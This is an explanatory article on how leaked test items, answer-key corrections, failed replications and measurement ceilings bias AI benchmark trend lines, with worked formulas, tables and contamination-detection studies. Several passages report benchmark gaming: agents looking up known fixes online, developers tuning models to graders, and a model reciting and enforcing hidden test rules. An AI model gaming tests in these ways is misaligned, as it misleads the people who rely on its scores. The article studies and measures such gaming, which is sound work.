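# How contamination, corrections, failed replications and measurement ceilings change AI benchmark histories and the trends drawn from them

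## From test scores to a trend line

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of items, such as exam questions, mathematics problems or programming tasks, and a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside evaluators run new models on the best-known benchmarks and publish the results. Over the years, these results form a benchmark record, which is the dated series of published scores on one test. Much of what researchers, companies and governments believe about the speed of AI progress comes from lines that analysts draw through these records. Analysts use the lines to estimate growth rates, to claim that progress has sped up or slowed down, and to forecast when systems will reach some threshold.

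Benchmark records change after publication. Researchers find test questions in training data and errors in answer keys, outside teams fail to reproduce published scores, and strong models answer nearly every question correctly, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Some of these discoveries overturn the trend analysts drew from the scores, and others barely change it. The effect depends on how analysts calculated the trend.

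### Scores and harnesses

The simplest score is the proportion of items a model answers correctly. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two ways to interpret it. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about progress are nearly always about generalized accuracy. If a model gets 60 of 100 items right, its benchmark accuracy is 60%. Its generalized accuracy is also estimated at 60%, but with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, because the model might have done better or worse on another 100 questions of the same kind.

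A harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which an evaluator runs a model on a benchmark. For agents, which are models that take many steps with tools, it is also called a scaffold. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), uses a slightly broader term, evaluation protocol, which also covers the choice of items and the scoring. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep scoring constant across models but to let prompts and settings vary when they want to find the best a model can do. That is sensible for judging one model, but it makes a trend line hard to interpret, because best-effort scores reflect improvements in harnesses as well as in models.

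*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, models a benchmark score as a function of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the test-time compute budget, the judge and the date, plus an error term. Anyone who plots scores against dates alone assumes that the benchmark, protocol, compute budget and judge stayed the same.

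### Choosing models and a scale

A record usually contains many more scores than the trend uses, because most analysts keep only the frontier series, the best score reached up to each date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) computes this series as a running maximum. A running maximum never falls, so a score that is too high stays in the series until a later model beats it. If a model whose true score is 50% is recorded at 58%, a later model's accurate 55% never appears in the series.

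Epoch AI prepared the data for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) in four ways: record-setting releases only; the numbered mainline releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best performance available on each day; and a version that interpolates between records, so that several releases close together don't look like faster progress. Its broad conclusions held for all four. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) selects its data less carefully. It projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 using only the ten models with "gpt" in their names, out of 32 in its source data, though its chart does show the other 22.

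Plotting scores as percentages on the vertical axis causes problems near 0% and 100%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. That is roughly 10.5 points a year, and a straight line at that pace would pass 100% about sixteen months later.

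The logit scale has no upper limit. It replaces a success rate p with ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds of success, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 on this scale, while a rise from 85% to 95% adds 1.21.

There is a rationale for the stretching. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

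score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here α sets how steeply the score responds to capability. The logit undoes σ, so within one benchmark equal steps in logits are equal steps in capability, provided the curve really has that shape. But the curve may not run from 0 to 100%, because faulty items can hold a perfect system below 100% and guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option test. Rescaling the two MMLU scores so that guessing counts as zero raises the logit slope from 2020 to 2024 by a quarter, from 0.51 to 0.64 a year.

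Some tests measure a quantity with no upper bound. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR introduced one such measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts plot their logarithm.

### Reading the line

The usual fitting method, ordinary least squares, picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of that line is the growth rate. On a logarithmic axis, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the yearly slope of the natural logarithm. A horizon that goes from 30 minutes to 4 hours in 21 months has doubled three times, or once every seven months. METR found about the same doubling time for 2019 to 2025.

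Doubling times look more exact than they are. The capability index of Ho and colleagues rises by 0.55 units a year at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Under their conversion to time horizons, 0.55 units is a factor of about 7.6 a year, or a doubling time of about four months. This figure is correct in a footnote but given as five months in the main text. Converting the two ends of the interval the same way gives doubling times from 3.4 to 5.0 months. The range widens when a forecast extends the line to a date or a threshold. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues project a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

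Analysts also choose the shape of the curve. Krakauer fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to the frontier series of five benchmarks, each with seven to ten points. On MMLU, all three scored within 1.1 of one another on the Akaike criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters, so it was hard to tell from seven points whether growth was steady or levelling off. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the best-scoring curve levelled off at 104%, above the highest possible score.

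### How errors in scores reach the slope

Four kinds of event disturb a benchmark record. Contamination occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's test items, their answers or close equivalents. A correction fixes faulty items, answer keys or scoring and alters results already on the record, as when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. A failed replication is an independent attempt, with the same test or a newly written equivalent, that does not obtain the reported score. A measurement ceiling is the level above which a benchmark cannot tell stronger systems apart. One benchmark can have several of these problems. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software repairs, because of both leaked items and faulty tests. Costa records such events beside the model releases, each with its own date, which determines how the event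 affects a trend.

Let y(t) be the observed score at date t. Let θ(t) be the true score, the one the same system would have earned in a fixed harness on a sound test that it had not seen and that still had items hard enough for it. The difference between them is the bias, b(t). Then

y(t) = θ(t) + b(t)

and, taking rates of change on both sides,

observed slope = true slope + rate of change of the bias.

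This identity is true by definition, whatever the cause of the bias, but it leaves out random noise. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) includes noise as a separate term in a theoretical model, where it grows as a benchmark becomes less able to distinguish between systems. The identity is useful because it replaces a vague worry that scores are inflated with a question that has a definite answer: did the inflation change over the period of the trend?

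Suppose the true frontier score on a hypothetical benchmark rises by exactly 10 points a year, from 40% to 70% in three years. The table shows how adding different biases to the scores changes a straight line fitted by least squares and extended to 90%.

| Bias in years 0, 1, 2, 3 (points) | Observed scores (%) | Fitted slope (points a year) | Line reaches 90% in year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
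| Constant: 5, 5, 5, 5 | 45, 55, 65, 75 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Growing: 0, 2, 4, 6 | 40, 52, 64, 76 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| One-time change: 0, 0, 8, 8 | 40, 50, 68, 78 | 13.2 | 3.8 |
| Growing from year 1: 0, 0, 3, 6 | 40, 50, 63, 76 | 12.1 | 4.2 |

A constant upward bias raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The forecast is still wrong because the raised line crosses the threshold half a year early. A bias that grows by 2 points a year adds 2 points a year to the slope.

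The one-time change produces a jump of 18 points between years 1 and 2, while scores rise at the true pace of 10 points a year before and after. An analyst who knows the date of the change can fit the two stretches with a step between them and recover the right slope. Otherwise, the analyst gets 13.2, the worst slope in the table, or reports the jump as a breakthrough. Such jumps can occur at a version break, a date when the items, scoring or harness change and earlier scores are no longer directly comparable with later ones. A correction can itself create a version break if nobody re-runs the older models.

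Whether an error is constant also depends on the axis. Inflating a score by five percentage points adds 0.20 logits for a model whose true score is 50%, but 0.75 logits for one at 90%. Steady inflation therefore leaves the slope in percentage points unchanged but steepens the slope in logits as scores rise from 50% to 90%. If an error makes every time horizon 20% too long, the error in minutes grows with the horizon, but the logarithms all shift by the same amount, so the doubling time is unchanged.

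### Level, rate and change of rate

Analysts use fitted trends to support three kinds of claim: a level (the best systems now solve 70% of these items), a rate (the frontier gains 10 points a year), and a change of rate (progress has been faster since 2024). The same record can be good enough for one kind of claim and useless for another. In the table, for example, inflating every score by the same amount makes the level wrong but doesn't affect the rate.

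The change of rate is the most fragile, partly because errors accumulate as scores are subtracted. A level needs one score, a rate needs the difference between two scores, and a change of rate needs the difference between two rates. Suppose each yearly score has an independent standard error of 5 points, as in the hundred-item test above. The gain from one year to the next then has a standard error of about 7 points, and the change between successive gains has one of about 12. If the true gain is 10 points a year, even a jump to 15 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Real analyses have smaller errors, because models that take the same items share some of the sampling error and extra data points help, but the change of rate is still less certain than the rate, and the rate less certain than the level.

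Ho and colleagues tested how often a fitted trend line shows an acceleration that didn't happen. They simulated steady progress, fitted a line with one bend, and flagged an acceleration whenever the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. This produced false alarms 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data, the fitted line bent in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after, a ratio just under their twofold threshold.

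Epoch AI has the stronger evidence that progress sped up. It fitted eight candidate curves to each of four capability measures, judged them mainly by how well they predicted scores up to six months ahead, and found acceleration on three of the measures. The best description used one line for reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and another for all other models. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well on any single measure, so the group declined to name a precise growth rate. In a shorter note, Epoch AI estimated that its own capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after. The earlier rate depends on estimates from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns are highly uncertain.

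Besides noise, bias can make steady progress look like acceleration. In the last row of the table, progress is steady but a bias starts to grow after year 1, so the yearly gains are 10, 13 and 13 points. A ceiling can make the same progress look like a slowdown. If a test tops out at 65%, the scores would be 40, 50, 60 and 65. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers had set out to improve and where software can check answers automatically. If training towards the style of such tests increased when reasoning models appeared, some of the acceleration could be bias that began to grow in 2024. Epoch's comparison of curves cannot settle this, because all the curves describe observed scores, which would include any such bias.

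Even if scores had no errors, the shape of a trend would depend on the scale of the axis. A time horizon that doubles each year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 hours, grows by more hours every year but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues relate their index to the time horizon by an exponential formula, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in hours. Readers can therefore check a claim that progress is accelerating only if they know which scale it uses.

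## Contamination: what it is and how it is detected

Contamination raises a model's benchmark score without equally improving its ability to answer new questions of the same kind. Developers have struggled with it since at least 2020, when OpenAI described in its GPT-3 report how hard it was to keep test items out of training data. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, reported 375 entries in the LM Contamination Index, a shared register covering various models and benchmarks. They also cited evidence that GPT models scored higher on old benchmarks than on new ones. Contamination could explain the difference, but benchmark designers also tend to make newer tests harder.

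### Degrees of exposure

In the simplest form of contamination, a test item enters the training data word for word, sometimes by accident. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, copied verbatim into the data for one stage of training Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish all of its training data. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model and has since fixed the error.

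A semantic duplicate is a training item from which a model can learn to solve a test item, even though the two are worded differently. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, includes a request for a function that flattens a nested list. The Olmo 3 training data contain a function that does this by a different method, with different variable names and comments. A model that has learned this function can solve the MBPP exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a more general training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

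Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's warning that an agent with web access may come across the original dataset or pages that republish parts of it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes the same problem in benchmarks built from old bugs in public software, where an agent can look up the known fix. Strictly speaking, this is not contamination, because nothing leaked in training. It is also easier to fix, because an evaluator can block access to the web and the project's history and rerun the same model, but cannot easily remove a memorised item from a trained model.

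In benchmark-targeted optimisation, or benchmaxxing, a developer optimises a model for a benchmark without using its test items, by generating similar problems, tuning the model to the benchmark's answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 paper from the research group GAIR, contrasts this with "benchleaking", in which test examples themselves enter the training data.

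A developer can create semantic duplicates of test items without ever looking at the test. MBPP's exercises are short and common, so a developer who generates thousands of practice problems in the same style will probably produce some that teach the solution to an MBPP item.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, is another borderline case. It asks a model to rebuild an existing program without access to the source code. The tasks are new, but the programs are open source, so during training a model may have read the source code, which amounts to the answer. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the developers' initial tests suggested that memorisation did not dominate the results, but the developers could not rule out that it contributed.

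### Searching the training data

Anyone with a model's training data can search it for test items, but for most leading models only the developer has that data. The usual method splits the test items and the training text into overlapping n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and removes training passages that share a run with a test item. OpenAI used 13-word runs for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such filters catch copies but miss paraphrases, translations and programs with renamed variables.

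Spiesberger and colleagues instead searched by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar content. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes altogether. For each problem in MBPP and in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, they took candidates from the closest 0.1% of each of five training datasets. They used one language model to judge up to 100 candidates per problem from each dataset, and a stronger model to check the pairs that the first had accepted.

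Every MBPP problem and 76% of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The researchers applied published decontamination methods to the confirmed duplicates. The most effective method, GPT-4's 50-character match, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Olmo's own pipeline removed 5.8% and 0.1%, and Anthropic's pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5 removed less than 1% of either. All the methods combined removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

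The prevalence figures depend on the accuracy of the judges. In a check against hand-assigned labels, the first judge accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Even a small error rate can inflate the CodeForces figure, because a problem counts as duplicated if the judges accept just one of its 100 closest matches. If 1.4% of false matches got past both judges, and these errors were independent, 76% of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. The MBPP result is more reliable, because the judges accepted 40% of the sampled matches, far more than false alarms would explain.

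The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds, because the first judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs they had labelled as "subsets" and they did not search most of the pretraining data.

### Gains beyond the leaked items

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on semantic duplicates improves accuracy only on the test items they resemble. They split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and measured accuracy on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

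| Benchmark and related benchmark | Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
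| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, and semantic duplicates worked as well as exact copies. Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, although Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that benchmark. On MBPP, they raised accuracy by 7 points on problems whose duplicates the model had not seen in fine-tuning. Training on texts that were close to the benchmark's items but not duplicates did not produce similar gains.

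Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalization for gains that reach the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that the gains don't reach related benchmarks is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little in common with logic puzzles. HumanEval is much closer to MBPP, since both consist of short Python exercises, and accuracy on HumanEval rose by almost 12 points. Some of what the model learned from the MBPP duplicates may have been general programming skill.

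These experiments used concentrated doses, so the researchers also tested a more realistic one. From the MBPP search, they estimated that each test item has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR problems, four for each of 125 problems. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models beat the clean ones on the other 125 problems by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 and 9.9 points for Qwen3.

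The Olmo result is the least certain of the three. The two versions were indistinguishable after five passes, and part of the final gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell. The number of duplicates per problem was realistic, but their share of the data was not, since duplicates of a single benchmark made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. Even so, the Qwen results show that a model can gain about 10 points on test problems that had no duplicate in the added data.

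### Testing without the training data

Most outside researchers cannot see what a model trained on, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour. One method uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of n words or word fragments w₁ to wₙ,

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | the preceding text)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each piece. If a model predicts the test items much better than comparable text it has not seen, it may have memorised them. However, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cautions, a low loss need not mean memorisation, since a formulaic question can be easy to predict. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss semantic duplicates, which do not teach the exact wording of the test.

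Completion tests check for memorised text by giving a model the first half of a test question and seeing whether it produces the rest word for word. An exact match suggests that the model memorised the question, but the first half may contain enough information to infer the second. A failure is only weak evidence against contamination, because training on an item can help a model solve it even if the model can't reproduce the text.

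A newly written replica avoids this problem by measuring accuracy instead of recall. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. It replicates GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems. Human annotators wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and the team matched the two sets on measures such as human solve rates and the number of solution steps. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

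The first version of the paper reported accuracy drops of up to 13%, which a later version lowered to 8%. Many of the leading models showed little or no drop. The largest drop is a fragile statistic because it is the most extreme of many comparisons. For a model that solves half the problems, sampling error alone gives each difference a standard error of about 2 points with sets of this size.

Testing a model on a replica can also fail to reveal contamination that raises scores on the replica and the original equally. This can happen when semantic duplicates or benchmark-targeted training help the model with every problem in a certain style. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy was nearly identical on seen and unseen problems, but about 20 points too high on both. A small drop on a replica is therefore stronger evidence against simple memorisation than against other kinds of inflation.

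### Altered tasks and hidden rules

Researchers can also change existing tasks and see whether a model adapts. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, modifies 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames. The reference solutions and automatic tests change to match, so an agent that follows the new instructions can still pass.

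In GAIR's replication, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. GAIR takes the drops as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. Leaked solutions are not the obvious explanation, because according to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects.

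But the changes may have made the tasks harder. If the added difficulty lowered scores by 13 points, a model with no special preparation would show the same drop as DeepSeek. Separating the two explanations would require comparing DeepSeek with human programmers or with models known to be unfamiliar with the original tasks.

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker looked for more specific evidence in what agents write while they work. Their report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), concerns Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks on the command line and hidden tests check the results. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 still applied the rule, which is hard to explain as a sensible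 guess about how the work would be graded.

GAIR repeated the study with one attempt per task and an automatic judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks (14.3%), and Kimi K3 did so on one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Kimi K3.

Some of these matches may be lucky guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions specify none. Music textbooks give standard ranges, so this match is weaker evidence of contamination than a match with an arbitrary rule. But lucky guesses and judge errors should affect the older model too, and its much lower counts suggest that such guesses and errors explain only part of the result.

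### Old mistakes and canaries

Errors in an answer key can also reveal memorisation. Suppose the key to a four-option question marks B as correct, and reviewers later establish that the answer is C. A model that memorised the old key should still choose B. Researchers can count how often each model repeats the discarded answer across many such items. If models chose at random when they were wrong, the discarded answer would account for a third of their errors, so a much higher share would suggest memorisation.

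Mistakes are rarely random, though, and an answer that misled the original annotators may mislead a model for the same reason. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which models choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Three lexicographers changed the label for "inherent" in one sentence, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the old answer. The models may have memorized it, or read the sentence as the first annotator did.

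The choice of items to review can also bias this test. Philippov and colleagues started with 4,917 items, changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. They reviewed an item only if at least six of eight variants of GPT-5.5 disagreed with its existing label. The corrected items are therefore mostly ones on which GPT-5.5 did not repeat the old answer, so it would show little sign of contamination on them regardless of what it had memorised. These items would be a fairer test of models that played no part in the selection.

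The same team's release included a canary, a unique string that a model should be able to reproduce only if it trained on the file. Canaries are easy to add, but they cannot detect training on copies with the string removed.

### Base models that recite test items

The clearest evidence of verbatim contamination comes from models that write out test items that were not in their prompts. GAIR tested four public base models, which have been pretrained but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants: ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu), DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) and MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi). The tests used 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, mathematics, science and programming.

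For each test question, the researchers gave the model a few solved examples followed by the question. They disabled the usual stopping rules so the model kept generating text after its answer. They then compared that text with the benchmark items that were not in the prompt.

An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, which makes a coincidental match very unlikely. Differences in capitalization and spacing did not matter, but paraphrases did not count. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own reference solution, not just write a program that passed the tests.

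ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. After answering one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order, including a spelling mistake in the original. MiMo reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, DeepSeek 9.1% and Hy3 6.7%.

All four models produced between 12% and 15% of the items in WinoGrande, but GAIR does not treat these matches as evidence of leakage. The benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that has seen one sentence can construct the other.

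For other benchmarks, too, a low figure does not prove that the training data were clean. The models had to generate the items on their own within a limit of 256 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the benchmark. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models on one benchmark than for comparing benchmarks.

### What the adjusted scores mean

GAIR's Anti-Hack score counts every leaked item as wrong and keeps the total number of items unchanged. On this score, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo fell from 80.01 to 75.03, Hy3 from 79.86 to 78.55 and DeepSeek from 77.95 to 76.48. About a third of the small losses for Hy3 and DeepSeek came from WinoGrande, where GAIR gives the matches less weight.

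These adjusted scores do not estimate how well the models would have done without leaks. A model that has memorised an item might have solved it anyway, but the Anti-Hack score always gives it zero. If the search has found every leak, and the leaks have not helped with other items, then

Anti-Hack score ≤ clean score ≤ original score

The second inequality also assumes that seeing an item never makes a model worse at it. For ERNIE on HumanEval, the clean score could lie anywhere between 3.66% and 100%, a range too wide to be of much use in estimating the model's ability.

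Accuracy on the items that ERNIE did not recite is more informative. It equals the Anti-Hack score divided by the share of items not recited, and the last column of the table gives it for four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Recited (%) | Original score (%) | Anti-Hack score (%) | Accuracy on items not recited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.00 | 3.66 | 100 (6 of 6) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.60 | 14.20 | 97 (71 of 73) |
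| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.21 | 17.21 | about 86 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6 | 59.15 | 32.81 | 50 (147 of 293) |

ERNIE's last place in the adjusted ranking does not show that it is the weakest model. It had the highest score of the four models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems where the strict rule found no leaks. Its Anti-Hack score for HumanEval was very poor, but it solved all six problems that it had not recited. Six problems are too few to show much. The clearest sign of inflation is on GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, where ERNIE answered 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the others.

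The Anti-Hack score can also be too high, because correct answers to undetected leaked questions still count. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with that version's reference solution. Under the strict rule, which requires both to be reproduced, its score fell only from 84.76% to 78.66%. When GAIR counted every reproduced question as leaked, the score fell to 1.22%, and ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks fell to 60.93. The strict rule gives stronger proof of each leak but misses many, so its adjusted score is a lower bound on clean ability only if it detects every leak.

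In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified and asks leaderboards to publish leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of items. Such a score is easier to interpret than one that counts leaked items as failures, and evaluators can compare models fairly on items that none of them has recited. But the remaining items may be easier or harder than the leaked ones, and training on the leaked items may have improved performance on them too. In the MuSR experiment, scoring only the unseen half would have removed none of the inflation.

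## What contamination does to the slope

Leaked test items can make a trend steeper or flatter, because the bias they cause can grow or shrink as models improve.

### Constant and growing leaks

Suppose a share p of a benchmark's items has leaked. A model answers a proportion m of the leaked items correctly and a proportion a of the others. If the leaked items are neither easier nor harder than the rest, a is also the score the model would have earned without leaks. Then

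observed score = (1 − p)a + pm

and subtracting the true score a gives

bias = p(m − a)

In the table, the true score rises from 50% to 60%, and models always get 95% of the leaked items right.

| Leaked share at start and end | Observed score at start (%) | Observed score at end (%) | Observed change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 10%, then 40% | 54.5 | 74.0 | 19.5 |
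| 30% throughout | 63.5 | 70.5 | 7.0 |
| 30%, then 38.6% | 63.5 | 73.5 | 10.0 |
| 40%, then 10% | 68.0 | 63.5 | −4.5 |

When the leaked share stays at 30%, the observed rise is 7 points instead of 10, because only the other 70% of the items can show progress. When the share grows from 10% to 40%, the observed rise is nearly double the true one. A share that starts at 30% has to grow to 38.6% to keep the slope correct, because each leaked item inflates the score by less as the model gets better at the unleaked items. The last row could describe a developer who starts filtering training data more carefully, so the new model scores lower than the old one even though it is better.

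Writing a′, m′ and p′ for the yearly rates of change gives the general rule:

observed slope = (1 − p)a′ + p′(m − a) + pm′

The last term is zero in the table because m stays at 95%. In practice, m depends on how often the leaked items appeared in a model's training text and how well the model retained them. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by inserting benchmark questions with their answers into the training text of small language models. The models had 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text.

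Accuracy on questions held out of training rose with model size, from 42.2% to 52.1%. Every model scored about 95% or more on questions inserted into the training data 144 times, so the gap between leaked and clean questions shrank from 54 to 43 points as model size increased. On questions inserted only four times, the gap grew from 6 to 16 points, because larger models learned more from a few exposures.

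If 30% of a test had leaked, the formula would give a rise of 6.6 points with 144 repetitions and 12.7 with four, compared with a true rise of 9.8. A constant leaked share therefore flattens a trend when models already answer the leaked items almost perfectly, but it can steepen the trend when those items were repeated only a few times.

The leaked items may also be easier than average. In that case, the bias is p times the difference between m and the accuracy the model would have had on those items without the leak. With 30% leaked and m at 95%, the leak inflates the score by 13.5 points if that accuracy would have been 50%, but by only 4.5 points if it would have been 80%. Esposito and Zhang argue, without measuring it, that easy items leak more often because they circulate more widely. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic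 duplicate in Olmo 3's training data.

### The argument that progress is inflated

The case that contamination has exaggerated recent progress depends on four claims:

- Newer models saw more test material than older ones.
- Seeing it raised their scores.
- The gains do not carry over to other tests of the same ability.
- The gains grew over the period that the trend covers.

Even if models see more test material every year, the effect on their scores could stay the same or shrink. Spiesberger and colleagues hypothesize that growing soft contamination explains part of the rise in reasoning scores, but their experiments did not compare models from different years.

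Exposure is likely to grow, because a newly written benchmark starts with no leaked items and the leaked share can only rise at first. Training datasets have also grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, as Spiesberger and colleagues point out, so more test items will end up in them unless filtering keeps pace. But once nearly every item has leaked, as seems to have happened with HumanEval for at least one model, further exposure can steepen the trend only by improving recall. The steepening is therefore likely to come early in a benchmark's life and the flattening late.

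Developers can also start optimising for benchmarks in pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method of ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and training on the closest ones. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples, so the method mostly selects related material rather than copies.

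Some developers, however, now screen their data much more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from benchmarks including Terminal-Bench, GSM8K and MATH-500, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. If such screening became common and worked well, the leaked share on newer models could fall.

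### Forgetting leaked items

Many experiments, including the fine-tuning experiments on semantic duplicates, show that exposure can raise scores. It is less clear how much of the gain remains when training ends. Bordt and colleagues studied this by inserting test questions during one early stretch of training and then continuing with clean text. They measured the length of training in multiples of the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends, about 20 tokens per parameter.

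For Bordt and colleagues' smallest model, every level of contamination still raised accuracy after one further multiple of clean training. After five multiples, they found no difference in accuracy between leaked and clean questions, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which the effect also faded, but with 144 repetitions it was still statistically significant after five multiples. Bordt and colleagues' phrase "completely forgotten" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

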